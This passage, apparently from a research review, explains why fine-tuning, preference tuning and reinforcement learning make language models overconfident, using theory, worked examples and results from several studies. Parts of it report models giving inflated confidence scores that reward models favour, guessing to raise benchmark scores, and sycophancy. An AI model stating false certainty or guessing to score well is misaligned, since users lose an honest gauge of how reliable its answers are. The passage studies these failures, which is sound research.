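Zhu and colleagues suspect that synthetic data harms calibration because it is too narrow. The synthetic Alpaca responses form tight clusters when plotted by meaning, while the OpenAssistant responses are more evenly spread. They admit that the link to calibration is mostly intuition. The two datasets also differ in who wrote them and in style.

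Data can't be harmful just because it is synthetic. The fine-tuned model that did well in Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison was also trained on machine-generated conversations. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B generate its own training answers for the maths and trivia tasks and kept the correct ones, and the model trained on them was the best calibrated of all. The diversity of the data remains a plausible explanation. A proper test would compare the results of training on a narrow dataset and a broad one of the same size, both generated by the same model.

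There is better evidence that repeated training harms calibration. Zhu and colleagues saw calibration decline with further epochs in almost every run. The reason may be one that Nakkiran and colleagues give for overconfidence in image classifiers. Developers often keep training a classifier after the loss, the penalty that training minimises, starts to rise on data the model hasn't seen, because accuracy is still improving. The classifier then becomes overconfident. Language models are usually trained only until just before that point, but three passes through a small set of instructions may take them beyond it. After the third pass, a model can assign a very high probability to responses it has practically memorised, and some of that certainty may carry over to new questions.

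How closely the test questions resemble the training data probably matters as much. Next-token training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, so any calibration it produces applies to questions like those in that text. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains hundreds of questions about obscure novels, each with the correct author. A base model that can identify few of the authors should spread its probability over many names. Fine-tuning trains it to put a high probability on one name every time, and it may do the same for a new novel whose author it can't identify.

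How closely the test data matched the training data explains much of the difference between the two training experiments. Xie and colleagues tested the model on the kinds of question it had trained on, and supervised fine-tuning gave excellent calibration. Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on exam questions and encyclopedia text, and supervised fine-tuning usually harmed calibration.

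The measure of confidence explains less than one might expect. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and samples follow the model's own probabilities, the probability of B is also the expected share of samples that answer B. Answer-token probability and agreement confidence are therefore almost the same. They differ on open questions, where the same answer can be phrased in many ways. In the Mistral lineage, for example, a change from short answers to sentences nearly eliminated confident errors without making the model more cautious. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping answers by meaning, so their result for this lineage deserves more weight than the count of 13.

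### Certainty about format and certainty about the answer

In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) suggest another way tuning could cause overconfidence. They argue that tuned models become overconfident partly because training conflates uncertainty about which option is right with uncertainty about how to write the answer.

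For a question with options A to D, the probability of the token B has two factors:

$$P(\text{B}) = P(\text{a letter comes next}) \times P(\text{B} \mid \text{a letter comes next})$$

Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that the next token is a letter rather than, say, the start of a sentence. If it is a letter, the model gives B a 50% chance, so the overall probability of B is 30%. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions should raise the chance of a letter to nearly 100%, because the answer is always a letter, without changing how the model divides probability among the letters. B would then end up at about 50%. But if training sharpens all the model's preferences, B's share among the letters rises too, and B might end up at 90% even though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

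Xie and colleagues' results show that the first factor can badly distort a confidence score. For the tuned Gemma 3 4B on yes-or-no reading questions, the raw probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than chance. Dividing it by the total probability of the valid answers, which removes most of the uncertainty about format, raised AUROC to 0.788. Uncertainty about format had therefore obscured which answers were doubtful. But across the models they tested, the division left ECE about the same, and the models were still overconfident. That fits the idea that tuning had also sharpened the second factor.

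It also complicates one piece of evidence from Huang and colleagues, the entropy of the first token. This entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on one. In the Tülu 3 lineage it fell at every stage, from 3.6 for the base model to 1.9 after RLVR. Huang and colleagues treat it as a measure of commitment that doesn't depend on length. But it would also fall if a model had merely learned to begin with a name instead of an introduction. The rising share of wrong answers among the confident ones is better evidence of harm, because learning the format doesn't raise that share.

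### Why some studies find no further harm from preference tuning or RL

The two studies that found little or no extra harm from later stages both started with overconfident models. Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF after supervised fine-tuning had raised ECE, and Xie and colleagues applied GRPO and DPO to a model that had been through reinforcement learning. In the Mistral and Tülu 3 lineages, by contrast, DPO came directly after supervised fine-tuning and made calibration clearly worse.

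The amount of training also matters. Huang and colleagues applied DPO for ten epochs to Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already tuned. Confident errors rose only from 1,615 to 1,630 in the first epoch, but reached 2,409 by the eighth. Between the first epoch and the tenth, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 while accuracy fell by less than five points, so the loss of accuracy explains under half of the decline in calibration. A short run on a tuned model can therefore look harmless even when a longer one would do harm. However, ten epochs is an extreme amount of preference tuning, and Huang and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test.

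There is much less evidence about RLVR. In Tülu 3, it raised the share of confident answers that were wrong from about 12% to 13%, the smallest change of the three stages. GRPO left Qwen3-4B's discrimination almost unchanged. In both cases, earlier training had already made the model overconfident, so a small additional effect doesn't show that RLVR does little harm to calibration. A fairer test would apply RLVR, supervised fine-tuning and DPO separately to the same base model, then compare the results on questions that none of the three had trained on.

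## Why training on rewards makes probabilities too extreme

Base models learn to predict the next token of text, and their good calibration is a by-product of that training. The reason it arises also helps explain why preference tuning and reinforcement learning tend to undo it.

### How next-token training produces calibration

Next-token training minimises log loss, also called cross-entropy. The loss on a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For example, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave the correct continuation a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1.

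Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a large group of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. The model could lower the top answer's probability to 60% and scale up the other answers to fill the gap. The loss would rise by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the top answer is right, and fall by 0.288 on the other 40%, because the right answer gains probability there. On average, the loss would fall by 0.023. This adjustment requires knowing how often answers with 70% confidence are right, but not which ones.

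Here, an "answer" includes all of its phrasings, so the adjustment lowers the probability of "Paris" and "It's Paris" together. The confidence is therefore the agreement confidence that repeated sampling would measure.

To see why this works for any level of confidence, let $c$ be the model's confidence and $a$ the share of these answers that are right. Multiply the probability of the top answer by $e^{\tau}$, then rescale all the answers so that they sum to 1. The average change in log loss is

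$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau.$$

Setting $\tau = 0$ makes no adjustment. The slope of the curve at that point is $c - a$, and the curve is convex (it bends upwards everywhere). If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, so $\tau = 0$ is the lowest point and no adjustment lowers the loss. If the model is overconfident, a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, and if it is underconfident, a small positive $\tau$ does.

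More generally, Nakkiran and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with $\tau$ depending only on the confidence, would lower its log loss on those questions. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no such adjustment would lower its loss. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally loss-optimal.

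### Which steps are proved and which are conjectures

The theorem holds for any model, regardless of its training, so it can't show by itself that base models are calibrated. Showing this requires two further steps, which Nakkiran and colleagues have only partly proved.

One assumption is that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. The best theoretical support for this is an earlier proof about networks slightly larger than those needed to represent a set of adjustments. If training finds the network of that size with the lowest loss, almost none of the adjustments can improve it further. Real training isn't guaranteed to find that network, but the assumption is still fairly modest because it only requires that the model have no simple improvements left.

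The other step in the argument is that the adjustments are easy to learn. This isn't obvious, because the adjustment applies to whole answers, while the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, the model may have to change the probabilities of its opening words, before it has named any city. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in Theorem 10 that a small circuit can make the necessary changes if it has access, at each point in the response, to the probability that the response will end in the top answer. The adjustment is therefore easy to compute from that probability, but the theorem doesn't prove that training will discover it.

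Nakkiran and colleagues therefore call the full mechanism a conjecture, and test it in two ways. In over 650 evaluations on trivia and maths, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. The researchers also trained small LoRA add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a school maths question alone. The better an add-on predicted this, the better calibrated the model tended to be, and most of the failures came when the model wrote a chain of thought first. The second test is more specific to the theory, but it has only 15 data points, all from one family of models and one dataset.

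The theory strictly applies only to questions from the same distribution as the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data is broad enough to cover most test sets, but they wouldn't be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Yet Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large base models could be well calibrated on TruthfulQA when given lettered answer options. The two groups measured confidence differently, so their views don't contradict each other, but the result suggests that it's hard to predict which questions are similar enough to the training data for the theory to apply.

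### Why the highest reward requires complete confidence

RLHF, DPO and RLVR all replace log loss with another objective, so the argument above no longer gives us reason to expect calibration. Models trained this way could still be calibrated, as Nakkiran and colleagues point out. To explain why they become overconfident, we have to look at which probabilities earn the most reward.

Consider a large group of questions with two possible answers, A and B, which the model has no way of telling apart. A is right for 60% of them and B for 40%. The model gives A a probability of $q$ on every question, and its answer is a random draw from its probabilities. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average log loss and the expected reward are

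$$L(q) = -0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1-q), \qquad R(q) = 0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

| Probability on A | Average log loss | Expected reward | Confidence minus accuracy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.727 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time, log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6, which is the calibrated value. Expected reward rises linearly with the probability of answering A, so it is highest when the model always answers A. Any answer of B lowers the expected reward because it has a 40% chance of being right instead of 60%.

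Always answering A raises the accuracy of the model's sampled answers from 52% to 60%. But a user who always took the model's top answer was already getting A, and so was already right 60% of the time. For that user, the only change is that the model's probability for A no longer matches how likely A is to be right.

The example depends on the model being unable to tell the questions apart. If reinforcement learning teaches it to recognise the ones where B is right, it can become more accurate, which justifies its extra confidence. The overconfidence comes from questions where training has taught it nothing new, because the reward still favours committing to one answer. To change this, the reward would have to depend on the model's confidence as well as its answer.

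### What a penalty for leaving the starting model changes

Developers often limit how far training can move a model. They subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes this as the most popular safeguard, which most implementations still use in 2026. Training then maximises

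$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the new probability, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

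$$\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

There is only one such optimum, because the objective is strictly concave, as *EXACT* (2026) notes.

For the group of questions above, the expected reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Suppose the starting model is perfectly calibrated and gives A a probability of 0.6, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Training multiplies those odds by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the odds become 11.1 to 1 and the probability of A rises to 0.917, even though A is still right 60% of the time.

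| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Probability on A | Confidence minus accuracy of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.317 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 0.388 |
| No penalty | 1.000 | 0.400 |

The penalty reduces the overconfidence but can't remove it, however large $\beta$ is. The Bayesian view in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) helps explain why. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a starting belief on new evidence. Here $\pi_0$ is the starting belief, and $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the evidence. But the reward in this example contains no new evidence. It is higher for A only because A is right 60% of the time, and the starting model's probabilities already reflected that, so the optimum counts the same fact twice.

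The same formula applies to both RLHF and RLVR, and DPO's training loss comes from the same penalised objective. But the formula describes the best possible solution, which real training only approximates. PPO, which many RLHF systems use, is an approximate optimiser, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), and developers usually stop training well before it converges. So knowing $\beta$ and the rewards isn't enough to calculate how overconfident a finished model will be.

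Not all developers use the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large projects from 2025 that trained reasoning models without it. The developers of one argued that a model shouldn't be kept close to its starting point if moving away helps it reason better. In the example, removing the penalty moves the optimum from 0.917 to 1. The few measurements so far found that RLVR changed calibration only slightly despite this more extreme optimum, perhaps partly because training stopped long before reaching it.

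### Preference collapse

With human feedback, the reward estimates what people prefer, so a natural goal is a model that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that RLHF doesn't achieve this even with a perfect reward model. In their example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the model favors apples by 90% to 10%. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model almost never gives the minority's choice.

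The cause is the same optimum as before. RLHF normally assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. If a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, substituting this into the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The tuned model matches people's preferences only by coincidence, for instance if $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model was evenly split. If 60% of people prefer answer A and the starting model was evenly split, but $\beta$ is 0.1, A gets 98% of the probability. If $\beta$ is 1 but the starting model already favoured A by 60% to 40%, A gets 69%. Without any penalty, the model that earns the most reward always gives the majority's answer, even if only 51% of people prefer it, as in Xiao and colleagues' example.

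They propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses, which makes the ideal solution match the reward model's preferences. In tests with Llama-2-7B, an adapted version of this method reduced the divergence between the tuned model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57. This shows that ordinary RLHF left a sizeable mismatch, but the divergence doesn't measure whether the tuned model was more extreme than the reward model or just different from it.

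Matching people's preferences also doesn't make a model calibrated. Suppose that 80% of annotators think Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that reproduced their preferences perfectly would say Sydney 80% of the time, and all of those answers would be wrong. Preference collapse can explain overconfidence about facts only if the tendency to exaggerate preferences also affects the model's answers to factual questions.

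In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) claim that tuned models favour the preferred response more strongly than people do. They say this carries over to pairs of responses the model hasn't seen, and that on multiple-choice questions it appears as a strong preference for one letter, whether or not that letter is right.

Their experiments are only indirect evidence for this. They tested four tuned models on 2,000 questions from MMLU and two other datasets, using the probabilities of the answer letters to measure confidence. ECE was between 0.14 and 0.20 before any repair, so the models were miscalibrated. But the researchers never compared the models' preference ratios with people's. They checked how often each model gave the preferred response in a pair the higher probability, but a model gets the same score whether it gives that response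 51% of the probability or 99%.

The results for Vicuna-7B are particularly hard to reconcile with the claim. Vicuna's ECE was 0.142, but it gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 23% of pairs, so it can't have been exaggerating people's preferences in most cases. The paper lists Vicuna as an RLHF model, but the appendix mentions only fine-tuning on shared conversations. Preference collapse probably didn't cause Vicuna's overconfidence.

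A direct test would need pairs of responses with votes from many people. Researchers would measure how much each model exaggerates the size of the majority before and after preference tuning, then check whether the models that exaggerate most also become the most overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

There is better evidence that tuned models concentrate probability even where no preference could justify it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), one option came up in more than 94% of calls on prompts where every option should have come up equally often. A comparison with base models indicated that post-training was responsible. These prompts have no right answer to learn, so greater knowledge can't explain the models' increased confidence. But instruction-tuned models have often been through both supervised fine-tuning and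 preference tuning, so the result doesn't show that rewards are the cause.

### When one temperature undoes the change

Kadavath and colleagues fixed most of their RLHF model's miscalibration with a temperature of 2.5. The result is interesting mainly because the same temperature worked on three different evaluations. A good fit would have been much easier to achieve with a separate temperature for each.

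They called this a "quick experiment" and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. The formula for the optimum shows when to expect such distortions.

Applying a temperature $T$ divides every log-probability by $T$ and then rescales. For this to recover the starting model, the result must equal $\log \pi_0(y)$ apart from a constant:

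$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\log \pi_0(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right) = \log \pi_0(y) + \text{constant}.$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta\,(T-1)\log \pi_0(y) + \text{constant}.$$

So one temperature undoes the change exactly when the reward increases linearly with the starting log-probability, with the same slope for every question, though the constant can differ. If the slope is $k$, training raises each starting probability to the power $1 + k/\beta$, and the temperature that reverses it is $T = 1 + k/\beta$. For example, training that raises probabilities to the power 2.5 would turn a 60% chance between two answers into 73%, and a 90% chance into 99.6%, and a temperature of 2.5 would exactly reverse this. The algebra is exact for one-token answers, such as the letters in a multiple-choice test. For longer responses, changing the temperature of each token is not the same as changing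 the temperature of the whole response.

There is reason to expect real rewards to roughly follow this pattern. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typicality bias, in which annotators prefer familiar text to unusual alternatives. A base model tends to assign higher probabilities to familiar text, so a reward model that learned this preference would give higher rewards to responses with higher starting probabilities.

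Rewards for correct answers also partly follow this pattern. Suppose the starting model is calibrated on two-answer questions and training reaches the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$. If the starting model gives A a probability of 0.6, the expected rewards of the two answers differ by 0.2, and a temperature of 5.9 restores the original probability after training. The table shows the same calculation for easier questions.

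| Starting probability on A, equal to its accuracy | After training | Temperature that restores it | Probability if the temperature is 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 5.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.998 | 5.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | above 0.999 | 4.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | above 0.999 | 3.1 | 0.92 |

The difference in expected reward can't exceed 1, while the difference in log-probability can grow without limit, so the relationship between them is nonlinear. A temperature that suits the hard questions makes the model underconfident on the easy ones. The error is small over most of the range, though, which might be why a single temperature works fairly well in practice.

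Adjusting the temperature cannot restore the original probabilities when rewards change the order of the answers. Suppose again that the starting model correctly gives A 60%, but annotators find B more convincing, so B's reward is higher by 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of A falls to 17%. Raising the temperature can bring it close to 50%, but never above, because B remains more likely at any temperature.

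*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compares training on task rewards with methods that only sharpen the base model's probabilities. In models with about 3 billion parameters, sharpening when the model answers could be competitive with reinforcement learning in accuracy, so some of what reinforcement learning achieves may be close to a change of temperature. This is weak evidence about calibration, because two models can have the same accuracy and very different probabilities.

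In 2025, Xiao, Hou and colleagues checked this more directly in four models. They fitted one temperature to each model and measured ECE on questions from the same datasets.

| Model | ECE as released | ECE with the best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 0.195 | 0.113 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| Mistral-7B with DPO | 0.201 | 0.080 |

Adjusting the temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error. Tuning didn't cause all of the remaining error, because base models aren't perfectly calibrated either. For example, the base Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.066 in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests on MMLU. Tülu's remaining ECE was 0.113, so roughly 0.05 of it may be distortion from tuning that changing the temperature can't reverse, though the two studies used different questions.

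For some models, a temperature of 2.5 would be too low to help much. On some prompts where every option should have been equally likely, the options' log-probabilities differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2.5 would still leave odds of about 270 to one.

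## Why fine-tuned models state too much confidence

Training on rewards can make a model's probabilities too extreme. The model learned to state its confidence in text from other examples and other rewards, so its stated confidence can be better or worse calibrated than its probabilities, and errors in stated confidence have some different causes.

### Asking a model compared with sampling it

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five RLHF models on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA. They concluded that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, which suggested that asking models for their confidence might get around the damage RLHF does to calibration. But most of the models were closed and didn't reveal token probabilities, so the researchers instead compared stated confidence with agreement confidence,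 the share of ten sampled answers to each question that matched the most common one.

The table shows ECE averaged over the three sets of questions, calculated from the study's results.

| Model | Agreement among ten samples | One guess with a stated probability | Four guesses with stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
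| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Asking for one guess and its probability helped only a little, and it didn't help Claude 1 at all. Most of the gain came from asking for four guesses and using the one with the highest stated probability. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The gain may also arise because the probabilities of four competing guesses should total no more than 100%, which tends to lower the highest one whether or not that answer is doubtful.

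Agreement among samples was also an easy measure to beat. If RLHF has made a model so repetitive that it gives the same answer in all ten samples, its agreement confidence is 1, and routinely writing "90%" looks well calibrated by comparison. The ranking hasn't held up on newer models either. Of the four measures that Müller and colleagues tried in 2026, only agreement confidence was well calibrated.

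Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues applied the same measure to base models and their tuned versions, and found the tuned versions worse calibrated however they asked. Tian and colleagues instead compared two measures on the same tuned model.

Both results can be true. Suppose a base model's stated confidence has an ECE of 0.10, and after tuning the ECE is 0.20 for stated confidence and 0.25 for agreement. Stated confidence is then the better calibrated of the two measures for the tuned model, even though tuning made it worse.

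The base models were also poorly calibrated when they had to write a percentage. Their average ECE was 0.393, compared with 0.608 for the tuned models with the template. With P(True), the base models were well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.096, but tuning raised it to 0.288.

### Reward models prefer high confidence scores

One possible cause is that reward models give higher scores to responses that sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to each prompt asking for a confidence score, and ended each response with a random score that was either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). A reward model then chose between two copies of the same response that differed only in the confidence score.

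The table gives the results for ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. The last column comes from a version of the test without the instruction, which is in the paper's appendix.

| What ArmoRM preferred | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence copy of the better response | 97% | 61% |
| High-confidence copy of the worse response | 87% | 53% |
| Worse response with high confidence over better response with low confidence | 59% | 11% |
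| Worse response over better response, neither with a score | 8% | 8% |

With the instruction, a single number at the end of the response reversed ArmoRM's ranking in about half of the pairs. Without it, ArmoRM's preference for confidence was much weaker. Results varied widely across other reward models. One from the OpenRLHF project preferred the high-confidence copy of the worse response 94% of the time with the instruction and 87% without it, while a chat model from Stability AI preferred low confidence without the instruction.

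The results for worse responses would be stronger evidence that reward models give higher scores to confidence regardless of quality if those responses were factually false. A worse response isn't necessarily wrong. Leng and colleagues' example, a response about how to detail a car, gives sensible advice about washing, vacuuming and waxing. A confidence of 9 would be reasonable there, and a reward model that scored it above a 2 wouldn't be making a mistake.

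This experiment also tests only confidence stated as a number. Reward models may well prefer "The answer is B" to "I think it's B, but I'm not sure", but the experiment doesn't measure that.

To test whether the reward model's preference changes the models trained with it, Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO twice, using the OpenRLHF reward model both times. The first run used ordinary prompts. In the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference could affect the scores that the model learned to write. The results below are for stated confidence on Commonsense QA, without a chain of thought. As before, accuracy plus ECE equals the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin.

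| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.589 |
| After PPO with ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.937 | 0.582 |
| After PPO with some confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.997 | 0.511 |

After the second kind of training, the model seems to have claimed complete certainty almost every time. The sum was at least 0.988 on all six sets of questions, and AUROC was never above 0.53, so its stated confidence had become nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the RewardBench test, this is much better evidence that a reward model's preference for confidence can ruin a model's stated confidence. The effect on Mistral-7B was weaker.

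Ordinary PPO did far less harm. Leng and colleagues describe it as making calibration worse, but for Llama 3 8B without a chain of thought, ECE fell on four of the six question sets. Accuracy rose by more than ECE fell each time, which suggests that the model became slightly more confident as well as more accurate. They also found that two models used a narrower range of confidence scores after preference tuning, mostly near the top.

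But the supervised fine-tuned model, which had not been trained with a reward model, already stated about 93% confidence on questions it got right 72% of the time. Reward models can therefore explain why this model's stated confidence went from too high to almost always 10 out of 10, but not why it was too high in the first place.

### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

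Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has an expected score of 0.25, and a model that abstains scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score.

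Guessing can raise a model's leaderboard score substantially. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and gets 10 of them right, so it scores 70. It ranks higher even though it gave 30 wrong answers and the first model gave none.

A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs $t$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

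$$p - t(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if $p > t/(1+t)$. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%.

Few benchmarks give models credit for expressing uncertainty. Of the evaluations that Kalai and colleagues reviewed from popular leaderboards, only WildBench gave any, and that was minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give none, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Benchmarks influence models only through the choices developers make to raise their models' scores. In RLVR, however, the same grading rule is the training reward, so it directly encourages guessing.

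Guessing is a different fault from overstating confidence. A model with no idea about a four-option question could answer "B, 25% sure". The grader checks only the letter, so this scores the same as "B, definitely", and a model that always guessed like this would be perfectly calibrated. The grading argument therefore explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they then claim to be 90% sure.

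Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a language model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions, so false statements alone are not evidence of miscalibration.

Grading answers only as right or wrong probably contributes to overstated confidence mostly because it doesn't measure confidence. If training with a biased reward model leads a model to write "10 out of 10" for its confidence, a benchmark that only checks answers won't reveal the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers may measure calibration privately, but they face little public pressure to improve it.

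### Models trust answers in their own turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when the chat template marks it as their own than when it marks the same answer as the user's. They call this ownership bias. They gave tuned models MMLU questions, each with an answer filled in, and asked the models how confident they were that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the model's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's turn along with the question.

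The table gives averages for the six tuned models, with the base models for comparison.

| Way of asking | Rise in confidence when the answer is in the model's turn | ECE, base model | ECE, tuned, answer in the model's turn | ECE, tuned, answer in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

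The size of the bias varied widely between models. On the verbal scale, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and under 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. It was generally smaller on other tasks, such as TruthfulQA, where the average rise was between 8 and 11 points. GPT-5.2, the one closed model in the study, showed the same pattern on MMLU, with rises of 8 to 22 points.

Sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with the user, should have the opposite effect and make a model more confident in an answer that comes from the user. Both tendencies may exist, with ownership bias the stronger in this experiment, where the user supplies an answer without arguing for it.

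"Ownership" is a slightly misleading name, because the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. The researchers filled in each of the four options one at a time, so the model would not have picked at least three of them. Its confidences in all four should add up to 100%, but when the options appeared in the model's turn, they added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. With the options in the user's turn, the totals were between 135% and 243%. The models were overconfident in both cases, and seem to have been especially likely to endorse answers that appeared under their own label.

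Part of the effect may also come from the wording of the question. For the percentage and the verbal scale, the prompts asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the experiment changed the wording along with the position of the answer. Asking about "the answer" in both positions would separate the two. The distinction matters for explaining the bias, but it matters little to someone who just wants a better confidence score.

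To reduce this overconfidence, a user or developer can start a new conversation, paste in the question and the model's answer as user text, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. This requires no training or access to the model's internals. On average, it closed about half of the gap in ECE between base and tuned models when confidence was measured with P(True), and over 80% of the gap when confidence was expressed as a percentage. On the verbal scale, the tuned models then had a lower ECE than the base models.

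### Whether the lower confidence is more informative

Because ECE can fall without any gain in discrimination, the remedy may simply have lowered the models' confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They plotted the confidence in each group and generally saw no clear separation. One encouraging exception was a group of wrong answers with confidences near zero in the user's turn but as high as 60% in the model's turn. For those answers, moving the text did more than lower every score by the same amount.

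The tuned models' Brier scores are another clue. One option in four is right, so a model that wrote 25% for every option would have an ECE of zero, no discrimination and a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answer in the user's turn, the tuned models averaged 0.208 with P(True), 0.352 with percentages and 0.181 on the verbal scale. Only the verbal scale did better than writing 25% every time, and the difference was small. The models' confidence scores could still rank answers well despite poor calibration, but they were almost no use when treated as probabilities.

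The verbal-scale average combines very different scores, about 0.06 for the two Qwen models and an average of 0.24 for the other four. A score of 0.06 requires good discrimination, so the remedy may work very well for some models. But the score is suspiciously good for Qwen3 4B, which got 27% of the MMLU questions wrong. That model would score about 0.05 if it gave full confidence to every answer it got right and divided its confidence evenly among the options on all the other questions. Few models come close to separating their right answers from their wrong ones that well, so this result needs replicating.

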